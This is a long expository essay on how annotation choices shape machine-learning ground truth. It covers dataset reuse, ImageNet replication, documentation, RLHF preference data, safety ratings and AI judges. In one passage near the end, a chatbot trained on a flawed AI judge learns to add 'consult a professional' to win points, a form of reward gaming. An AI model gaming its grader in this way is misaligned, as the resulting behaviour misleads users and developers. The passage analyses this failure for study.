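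Another reason is that some annotators had no way of finding out what the researchers counted as correct. One of the researchers had set the correct answers using the detailed rules, which required a ramp to have a handrail. Annotators who had only the general instruction might reasonably have thought that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without one, and they could still have been marked wrong however long they studied the photograph.

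This also affects the experiment's main result: people with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, and people with the general instruction 74.9%. Part of the difference must be because only one group knew the marking scheme. The rules clearly helped people give the answers the researchers wanted, but those answers may not have correctly identified the entrances that wheelchair users could get through. Someone could check by asking wheelchair users to try them.

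Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, described bonuses in ordinary language instead of formulas to people labelling emotions. In their preliminary results, one description improved performance on difficult tasks, but the choice of description made no difference on easy ones. They based the successful description on Peer Truth Serum, a method that pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's, so some of the improvement may have come from workers thinking harder about what others would answer.

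*The Consensus Trap* reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data and attributes this to the volunteers' motivation. But volunteers usually choose subjects they already know something about, so they might have done better than the average crowdworker even if they had been paid.

The experiment by Shaw and others is the most relevant to "majority rules" tasks. It compared 14 incentives, four of which linked pay to performance. According to Ho and colleagues, only one of those four, a penalty for workers whose answers disagreed with other people's, produced a statistically significant difference from the control group. Workers can best avoid that penalty on a factual question by finding the right answer, but if the question is whether a joke is insulting, they can avoid it by guessing what everyone else will say.

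## Whether labels keep their meaning when they are reused

Someone who downloads a finished dataset can rarely tell how fast the annotators had to work, what they earned, or what the client wanted the labels for. This would matter little if labels made for one purpose could serve another without loss. Each new user can test this by checking whether the labels suit their own purpose.

### Twenty SUVs

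Suppose a client has photographs of 100 vehicles, 20 of which are SUVs. The client counts SUVs as cars and trains a model that matches the client's labels on every photograph, for a score of 100%. A second client has a separate class for SUVs. When it tests the same model on the same photographs with its own labels, the model labels all 20 SUVs as cars and scores 80%. Neither client has made a mistake. The team in the gas station project was unsure whether to count SUVs as cars, and either choice would have suited some later users and not others.

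Replacing "SUV" with "car" converts the second client's labels into the first client's. The reverse requires looking at the photographs again, because the first client's labels don't distinguish an SUV from a hatchback. If a third client sorts vehicles by weight for a road toll, neither set is enough, since some SUVs are over the weight limit and others aren't.

The same labels can suit one new purpose but not another. The label "frog" in CIFAR10H would work for a photo search engine or a children's game, but not for a biologist who needs to know the species.

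A client could run the test on a sample, as long as it allows for ordinary disagreement between annotators. Suppose its annotators relabel 500 of the old items for the new purpose, and 12% of their labels differ from the old ones. If two teams using the old guidelines would have differed on 10%, reusing the old labels adds little error. If they would have differed on only 2%, most of the mismatch probably comes from the change of purpose.

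### Jaton on necessary bias

Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, argues that a ground-truth dataset defines what an algorithm has to learn. He starts from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed that a learning system needs some "bias", meaning a basis other than fit to the examples for preferring one generalisation over another. Without any bias, the system could only look up examples it had already stored. Jaton extends this to datasets, arguing that the first client's decision to count SUVs as cars is also a bias, and that without some such decision the model would have no correct answer to learn.

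This stretches Mitchell's idea, because Mitchell's biases are whatever guides the system apart from the labelled examples, and Jaton's are mostly in the examples. Jaton's conclusion doesn't depend on Mitchell's idea, though. Somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer before anyone can train or score a model.

Jaton divides the work of building a dataset into defining the problem, collecting the data and choosing the labels. Someone who reuses the dataset inherits all of these decisions, and he thinks this is true even for "unsupervised" algorithms, which learn without labels. He looked at four papers on such algorithms that were finalists for an award at a 2019 computer vision conference. Each paper tested its algorithm on labelled datasets, mostly ones that other researchers had built. Jaton admits that he chose the four somewhat arbitrarily, but they show that algorithms trained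 without labels can still depend on them for testing.

If every dataset needs such decisions, it makes no sense to treat each one as a moral fault. Jaton still writes that people must fiercely criticise and fight biases such as those of search engines that marginalise women. But he worries that computer scientists, who know that learning needs bias, will stop listening to critics who demand its removal. He also thinks that broad ethical principles are vague enough for companies to endorse them without changing anything.

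Jaton would rather judge a project by whether its members stopped to doubt their choices and looked into the alternatives. He suggests a graph of how many doubts they recorded about the problem, the data and the labels, on which a larger area indicates more morality. A team could inflate its area by recording many trivial doubts, so readers would still have to consult the documents behind the graph, as Jaton acknowledges. But a note that the first client had considered a separate class for SUVs would be useful to the second client, whether or not it showed anything about morality.

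### Mushrooms and Mars

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, that every ground truth is a human construction and that different choices would have produced a different one. In their best examples, someone dropped a distinction for a good reason, and later users needed it.

One widely used dataset labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". The labels came from a field guide that listed the edibility of some mushrooms as unknown. Whoever prepared the data grouped these with the poisonous ones and did not record which they were. This grouping is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which features go with toxins, because some of the "poisonous" mushrooms may be harmless.

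Another example is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. A crater counted as fresh only if it was missing from one image of the spot and present in a later one. A new crater in a place with no earlier image therefore counted as "not fresh". The rule works for dating impacts, but a model trained on these labels to recognise old craters would be learning partly from new ones.

A third group of researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then merged the types into five and trained another model, which was right 92% of the time. As with Goodwin's soil colours, some of that gain comes simply from merging the categories. Which labels are better depends on the user. People choosing a landing site for a rover need to know whether the five types still separate safe ground from dangerous ground, which the accuracy score doesn't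 measure.

Other examples in the paper are about the data more than the labels. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had so little memory. Models trained on them still can't classify a full-size scan unless someone shrinks it. The label "7" is correct at either size, so the failure is in the model. In a medical case, researchers used public MRI data that someone had already processed without documenting it. The processing made the task artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

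*Position* asks dataset creators to state the conditions under which their labels apply and to explain how other choices could have changed the results. It also asks them, where possible, to build several ground truths for one problem and compare models on each. The paper calls this aim "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a particular context, and states that it is not a quantity. Users therefore have no way to tell how widely a dataset can be reused. Comparing labels made for the old and new purposes, as in the SUV example, would at least measure the difference for one case of reuse.

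In response to the objection that more data could solve the problem, the paper also argues that no solution can eliminate the contingency of ground truths. This is true, but users want to know whether a different choice would have changed their own results, and sometimes it would not have.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The best-known test of whether labels keep their meaning when reused is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing as little as they could. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, which had supplied many of the originals. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class, using instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers saw each photograph.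 The share of workers who selected a photograph is its *selection frequency*, a rough guide to how easy it is to recognise.

The researchers then picked ten photographs for each of 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. Existing models scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

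Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool to see how much the choice of photographs mattered. They checked all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% of workers had selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
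| The ten that workers selected most often in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The average score therefore varied by about 14 points between test sets whose labels were all correct, as far as the researchers could tell. In the measurement view's terms, valid labels could still produce a score that was a poor guide to how a model would do elsewhere. The annotators affected the score because their votes determined which photographs the test sets included.

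Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the original drop to noise in those votes. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of people would select an easy photograph and 60% would select a hard one. If eight out of ten workers select a photograph, it could be either kind. The chance that it is easy is 86% if it comes from a collection in which 80% of photographs are easy, but 29% if it comes from a pool in which only 20% are.

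ImageNet's creators had filtered out most of the confusing photographs, but the new pool from Flickr still contained them. So when Recht and colleagues matched an old photograph to a new one with the same votes, the new one was probably harder. The researchers couldn't detect this difference with only ten votes, even by rechecking them.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the replicators had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new ones. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in model accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from how the replicators had used their annotators' judgments, so it is poor evidence that models do worse on new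 photographs of the same difficulty.

The models ranked in almost the same order on both test sets. A model that was one point better than another on the original set was, on average, about 1.1 points better on the new one. AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th on both. Someone reusing ImageNet's labels only to choose the better of two models would therefore usually have made the same choice with the new photographs. But a model's 83% accuracy on the original set would have overstated its accuracy on the new one.

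This reassurance is limited because Recht and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date and, more importantly, kept the classes the same. When the classes change, the models' ranking can change too. In the vehicle example, a rival model that recognises SUVs and gets 90 of the 100 vehicles right by the second client's labels would beat the model that scores 80, but it would lose by the first client's labels, on which that model has a perfect score.

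### What a useful record would contain

If annotators labeled an SUV as a "car", documentation can't restore the lost detail, but a second client who read it might know to check the labels. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document, the datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains, how its creators collected it, and which uses they recommend or restrict. A datasheet should help users choose suitable data, and writing one should make the creators think about what they are doing. Because software that fills in datasheets automatically could bypass that thinking, Gebru and colleagues are wary of it.

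In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) considered the people who produce crowdsourced labels and their individual and collective identities, which datasets usually leave out. Miceli and colleagues' record of decisions would cover whose categories the annotators used and who settled disputes.

The second client would learn more about the SUVs from some of these records than from others. A datasheet might list the classes as "car", "truck", "bus" and "other", which is accurate but doesn't show how SUVs were labeled. A description of the annotators could help if people in different countries use "car" differently. The record that Miceli and colleagues want might note that the annotators asked about SUVs, and that the first client ruled they were cars because its software treats the two alike. The second client could then see that the ruling didn't suit its own software.

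### How often anyone keeps one

Records of this kind are still uncommon. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, and how many items they labelled for 86.0%. But researchers released the guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks, and described any training of annotators for 18.7%. Without the guidelines, a later user can't find out which category SUVs were meant to go in.

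A language model extracted these figures from the papers. On a test sample, it agreed with the researchers' settled answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.59). People disagreed relatively often about whether a paper had made its guidelines available, so 34.1% is a rough figure. It may also be too high for the field, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation prominently. A paper that doesn't mention training may still describe work by trained annotators.

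In 2022 the field introduced a checklist for researchers that covers, among other things, how they handled annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in how papers reported annotation. Reporting was already improving before the checklist and kept improving afterwards, but more slowly. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model reported less than papers that built a dataset, which is unfortunate when a paper's main claim rests on the evaluation.

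Datasets that include human voices have similar gaps in their documentation. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, read the documentation of 114 of them. Information about annotation and the source of the data was fairly common, but most of the other things they looked for were missing, even though they counted a topic as covered if the documentation mentioned any one aspect of it. Very few datasets came with a plan for removing records, numbering versions or retiring the dataset. Few people had adopted the existing standard machine-readable formats.

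Dataset documentation most often omits the information that matters most for reuse. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first released in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets. They found that 95% described tasks the data had already been used for, and 39% described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled it. Only 2% mentioned another way of doing so, and 2% named a use for which the data was unsuitable. Some of the missing information may be in the accompanying papers, which the researchers deliberately excluded.

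They also noticed that people tend to supply information when a repository's form has a field for it. All 50 datasets from two of the four repositories stated their licence or terms of use, compared with 12 of 25 on Hugging Face. Requiring people to fill in a field for unsuitable uses might therefore achieve more than appealing again to researchers' sense of responsibility, though some would no doubt enter "none".

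### Whether records improve later use

It is harder to show that documentation leads to better decisions. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), an analysis of 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, reports an experiment suggesting that a section on how to use the data can help promote a dataset. But people can still use a popular dataset for the wrong purposes. The paper also mentions an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the section on limitations the hardest to write.

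Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) studied whether engineers notice ethical problems in training data and act on them. It pointed out that nobody yet knew how engineers would adopt documentation tools such as datasheets. According to *Right the docs* (2023), a later experiment by Boyd had practitioners reflect on problematic datasets and found that datasheets helped. This is encouraging, but an engineer with a deadline may notice that a dataset counts SUVs as cars and use the labels anyway. *Right the docs* also cites research at Microsoft that found documentation practices to be "largely ad-hoc and myopic".

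In the ImageNet episode, records of how the labels were made plainly improved what later researchers learned. Recht and colleagues could attempt a replication because ImageNet's creators had carefully described their procedure, including the instructions for workers. Engstrom and colleagues could then check their own explanation of the replication's results against Recht's raw data, using some workers' votes to choose photographs and the remaining votes to test the choice. They could not have done this if Recht's team had kept only the final labels. One episode can't show that records usually help, and these researchers were unusually determined readers.

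*Position* acknowledges that documentation takes work but says the work is necessary. Garfinkel's argument about rules raises a more awkward problem, because it applies to documentation too. For example, someone who wrote "SUVs count as cars" in 2019 may not have thought about electric pickups with a covered bed.

Creators can prepare for such cases by keeping the material as well as the description. If they keep the finest categories their annotators used and each annotator's label, later users can merge categories as needed and see which items annotators disagreed on. If they can lawfully share the photographs, the second client can have someone pick out the SUVs from the 80 or so vehicles marked "car" in a few minutes.

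## Preference comparisons and safety ratings for language models

Developers use annotators' choices between chatbot replies, along with ratings of whether a reply is safe, to shape how language models behave. The dataset usually records only the choice, so someone who doubts a comparison can reread both replies but won't learn why the annotator preferred one. A vehicle label is easier to check because anyone who doubts it can look at the photograph again.

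### From choices to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices by giving every reply a single score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

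Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ turns the gap between them into the probability that an annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies and 70 choose A. The gap that fits best is the one that predicts 70%, which is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. But those 70 choices could have come about in quite different ways:

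- Everyone was unsure, and each annotator had a 70% chance of picking A.
- Seventy people firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B, perhaps because A contains a joke about religion.
- Everyone liked B better, but the guidelines favoured replies with bullet points, like A, and 70 people applied that rule.

The gap is 0.85 in every case, so a single round of choices can't distinguish the cases. Asking the same people again would help, because about 42% of the unsure annotators would give a different answer the second time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while nobody with a firm view would. Removing the rule about bullet points would also help, because the answers would change only if the rule had produced them.

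The problem can appear when there is a third reply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. But if 70 people firmly rank the replies A, B, C and the other 30 rank them C, B, A, then A beats C only 70% of the time, and no set of single scores can fit all three results.

Training can also turn a modest gap into a near-certainty. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). A chatbot that began equally likely to give either reply will give A 70% of the time if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 4,800 to 1, and the 30 people who objected to the joke will almost never see the reply they preferred.

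Reducing a comparison to a single score does little harm if all the annotators were unsure. But if they chose a reply because the guidelines favored bullet points, the reward model may learn that bullet points are good in general, and the chatbot may start using them in letters of condolence. A single score works best when one reply is plainly better, for example because the other gets a sum wrong.

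### Whether there was a preference to record

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators' responses don't express a preference. The paper draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Such people may answer to be cooperative, without having an opinion. Others form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so slightly different wording can produce a different answer.

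The researchers looked for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 such pairs, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

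In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these gave the annotator no basis for a preference and that in 14 the annotator formed a view on the spot. For instance, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't indicate how many ratings in general have no real preference behind them. The greeting example may also have a more ordinary explanation, since PRISM participants could see replies from several models side by side, and a rating may depend on the other replies shown.

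Annotators' inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But someone who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

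Statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's can already estimate how erratic each annotator is, which a defender of the measurement view could point out. The researchers accept this but argue that different faults need different remedies. A team should discard answers from people with no opinion, but improve the question when answers depend on its wording. Repeating items also can't reveal that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting".

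### Extending, informing or deciding

Suppose a user asks for a song's lyrics, which include a slur, and the chatbot supplies them. Most annotators call the reply offensive, but the developers think it is fine. Whether the annotators have made a mistake depends on what their job was. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or exercise some authority of their own. The evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views.

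| What annotators do | When a label is wrong | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The designers would have answered differently | Treat it as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | The label doesn't match the fact | A majority vote can be reasonable |
| Give evidence about a community's views | The label misreports those views | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | No outside answer exists, though the decision must still be reasonable | Settle it by a fair procedure |

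The designers can overrule the annotators about the lyrics if the annotators' job was to apply the designers' judgment to more examples. But if their job was to report what the public finds offensive, the designers have learned that their own view is unusual, and overruling the annotators would defeat the purpose of asking them.

Authority is the least familiar role for annotators. Coyne compares annotators who have it to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act whether or not the developers agree. A lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority. Annotators would have it only if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company accepted their decisions.

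Coyne uses the distinction to reread two influential papers from 2022. In the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and they answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. All of this fits the extension role. But they also told annotators to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standards, and they asked applicants to assess their own ability to recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which matters more if annotators are supposed to know something the designers don't.

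In the Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers as sources of evidence. This reading is less secure than the one of InstructGPT, because the researchers' stated aim was to test their training techniques, which may not require a settled view of what the labels mean. The researchers also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which made the labels less independent.

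On the extension model, accepting what Miceli and colleagues call imposition is the annotator's job. Coyne objects when a company claims to follow the public's values, or independent experts, while keeping the final say for itself. The company may then appear to share responsibility for harmful replies when that responsibility is its own.

Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each question. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, people with medical knowledge can judge a dosage, and a community's members can report what offends them. For political controversies, Coyne prefers to give authority to a representative panel, even over whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Many people would object that a panel should not vote to withhold a well-documented fact. The proposal also shows that a preference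 comparison can combine several questions, since an annotator who clicks on "A" may be judging its tone, accuracy and politics at once.

### Google's raters

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an article by the journalist Varsha Bansal about the people who rate Google's Gemini models. Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. The company's raters include former teachers, writers and people with doctorates, and most of its more specialised raters work in the United States.

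One rater said she saw a prompt and two replies, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and marked any violations. This is an example of Coyne's extension role. But she said the guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently, and raters had "no idea" how Google used the results.

When two raters disagreed, they held a "consensus meeting". One rater said that the more domineering of the two would bully the other into changing their answers. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal interviewed, said that working together can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. Such meetings can greatly affect a reward model. If they turn a 70–30 split into 100–0, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores rises from 0.85 to infinity, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

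Raters could skip prompts they didn't understand until December 2024, when Google told its contractors to have them rate the parts they did understand and add a note. One rater said he then had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he knew nothing about. If the note doesn't stay attached to the rating, later users of the data can't tell his guess from a physicist's judgment.

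Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact" its models. If so, these raters test Gemini more than they train it, though Google presumably acts on the results.

A survey suggests that some of these complaints extend beyond GlobalLogic. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One former worker for the platform Outlier, a business expert, called the projects "subjective" and complained that the company described them as objective. A reviewer without business expertise had also marked the worker down.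 The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* describes similar guesswork in Indonesia. One trainer, Juli, wrote prompts and checked two chatbot replies to each. If both replies were accurate, the platform considered her prompt too simple, and she had to make it harder until the chatbot made a mistake. This is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, but the resulting comparisons contain far more failures than ordinary conversations do. On another task, Juli got three stars out of five for a recording because her voice was too loud, though she hadn't known that sound quality counted.

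### What confidentiality hides

All these accounts come from interviews and surveys. None of the researchers or journalists sat beside a rater, as Chandhiramowuli did in India, so they couldn't compare ratings before and after a consensus meeting or see how often one rater gave way to another.

Non-disclosure agreements make such observation difficult. Raters who sign them can't describe their projects in detail, even on a CV, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian. The Nation (2025) reports that the number of Google's contractors isn't public, and cites one estimate that up to 12,000 people do AI work for it through seven to ten firms. Speaking openly may also be risky. AFP reports that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about pay and conditions. The timing could easily discourage other workers from talking, though it doesn't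 prove the complaints caused the dismissals.

*Decoding Alignment*, which examined what five language model developers had published up to September 2025, found that they usually explained how annotators compared replies but wrote much less about how they had chosen and trained the annotators. It also found that the developers disclosed less about human feedback in recent documents than in earlier ones.

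Researchers can more easily reach the people who design tasks. For *Locating Risk*, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who had posted tasks involving disturbing material on crowdwork platforms. With no common standard, the designers used their own assumptions about what would upset workers to decide whether to include a warning. Many thought warnings could reduce data quality. Warnings may also affect the labels, because people who find violence upsetting can avoid the task and leave its safety ratings to those who mind it less.

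### Experts and the crowd on 350 conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents an unusually open collection of safety ratings built by Google researchers. They started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

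Safety experts at Google had rated the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. Only the experts called the chatbot's reply unsafe in 30% of the conversations (about 105), and only the crowd did in 4% (about 14). Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, or to have noticed dangers that most raters missed.

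These experts also wrote the guidelines for raters. If raters are supposed to judge as the experts would, the crowd was wrong about all 119 conversations, but if they are supposed to report what the public considers unsafe, the experts misjudged the public. Which interpretation is right depends on what Google wanted the ratings for, so we can't tell from the percentages.

The meaning of "unsafe" also depended on how the researchers combined the answers. Raters answered 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall rating "unsafe". If a rater had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and the mistakes were independent, the rater would call a safe conversation unsafe 28% of the time. In the actual data, 33% of the overall ratings were "unsafe". Some of those may have come from mistaken answers, which makes it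 more striking that the crowd was still more lenient than the experts.

The other part of the dataset contains 990 conversations, rated by people in India and the United States. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one in which the user confirms that everything is fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for "any" reason. Some people might find the reply cold and others considerate, but it is hard to see how it could be dangerous.

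With 104 ratings of a conversation, researchers can see whether it divided people. An ordinary project has too few raters per item to do this reliably. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will do so about 35% of the time, so the final label depends heavily on who rated it. Even with 104 ratings, Aroyo and colleagues couldn't fully separate sincere disagreement from the effects of mistakes and badly designed questions.

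### Red paint and distorted faces

Written comments can help explain ratings. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. The prompts came from a collection designed to get harmful images out of models. Each person rated about 50 images for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, once for themselves and once for other people. Participants also wrote 5,372 optional comments.

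One prompt described red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight annotators called the resulting image violent and four called it not harmful. One annotator commented that some people could see violence in it, but that the prompt mentioned paint, not blood. The instructions told annotators to concentrate on the image, yet many also judged the prompt. Some thought a prompt was racist but the image harmless. A single harm rating can't show whether an annotator was rating the prompt or the image.

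Models also often distorted faces and bodies, and some annotators found the results disturbing, although the task didn't mention image quality. One took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", while another wrote that an image was harmless and the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". A developer might treat the distortion as a quality problem and not a safety problem. That would be a mistake if "safe" means unlikely to upset anyone, but not if it means free of forbidden content.

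People generally thought the images would harm others more than themselves. Men's average ratings were 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's were 0.98 and 1.21. The difference between men and women stayed almost the same when Wang and colleagues removed all 350 images that were sexual or about gender, which suggests that women's reactions to those images don't explain it. The gaps are modest on a five-point scale, but the same person can rate an image differently depending on whether the question is about harm to themselves or to others, and many safety questions don't specify.

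The comments are less representative than the ratings because a third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each. The comments are good evidence that people sometimes judge distortion or the prompt, but not of how often annotators who left no comments do so.

### What a written policy can settle

A company can answer many of these questions in its policy by telling raters to ignore the prompt and distorted faces, and to consider harm to a typical user. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and there is no obvious reason safety ratings should differ.

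GlobalLogic's raters received a rule of this kind in April 2025. According to the document the Guardian saw, repeating hate speech was no longer a safety violation as long as the model hadn't generated it. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said Gemini could now repeat a racial slur the user had used, but couldn't introduce one. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed. Raters can usually apply the rule consistently by checking whether the slur appears in the user's message.

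Raters can be consistent at any one time and still produce an inconsistent dataset if the guidelines change. If they label one batch of replies under an old rule and another under a new one, the same reply could be "unsafe" in the first batch and "safe" in the second without anyone making a mistake. A model trained on both batches would learn from contradictory labels, and a statistician might blame careless raters. Recording the guideline version with each label would prevent this confusion.

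A stronger reply to the critics is that many harms aren't seriously in dispute. Few people want a chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicide or help someone build a chemical weapon, and disagreement about song lyrics is no reason to doubt those cases. Google's experts classed only about a fifth of the DICES conversations as "debatable", even though people had made them deliberately provocative.

That is a good argument for firm rules about serious harm, but people who agree on the rule don't always agree on the rating. The chemistry experts who tested Anthropic's model presumably all opposed chemical weapons, yet they disagreed sharply about how much it had helped.

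### When a model applies the rubric

Developers increasingly have a language model compare or grade replies, which *Decoding Alignment* describes as part of a broad shift towards feedback from models. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges which reply follows them better. For other tasks, people write a rubric that lists criteria and may give points for each. Anthropic still has workers on outside platforms do some of this work, according to its system card.

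Some of the judgment moves to whoever writes the rubric. In Coyne's terms, when the designers choose the principles, the principles extend the designers' judgment. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles instead, so the model extends that group's judgment.

The model does the rest of the interpretation. Suppose a rubric gives a point if a reply "advises the user to see a doctor when symptoms are serious", and the user has had a headache for three days. The model has to decide whether that is serious. Garfinkel's argument about rules applies here as much as to the clinic's coders, because no rubric can list every symptom. The model relies on what it learned in training from a vast amount of human writing and often from earlier human labels. Coyne notes that its answers may therefore reflect community standards, something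 more like independent moral thinking, or a mixture.

A human annotator who is unsure about the headache may ask a supervisor, and the question can lead someone to fix the rubric. An AI judge usually gives a score without asking. It may apply the same questionable reading to 100,000 replies, and running it again will mostly produce the same scores. The labels would then be highly reliable in the statistical sense, whether or not they were valid. Training a chatbot on these scores can make the problem worse. If the judge gives the point to any reply containing "consult a professional", the chatbot will learn to add those words even where they aren't needed, such as in answers about paper cuts.

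Eckman and colleagues summarise research in which language models match people on narrow, well-structured tasks, and sometimes outperform crowdworkers, but can fail on ambiguous or subjective ones. Models can also favour whichever option comes first, which a team can test by swapping the two replies and repeating the comparison. It is harder to find out whether a model applies the word "serious" as doctors or patients would. A team can't establish this by checking one model only against another, because evaluation without people is circular.

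### People who check the machine

Having a person review the judge's labels seems an obvious safeguard. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people do this kind of review, using the emissions tables described earlier. The researchers prepared the supposed AI figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

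Average accuracy was about 67%, not much better than the 57% someone would get by rejecting every figure without looking. Accuracy depended mainly on the type of mistake. People caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission.

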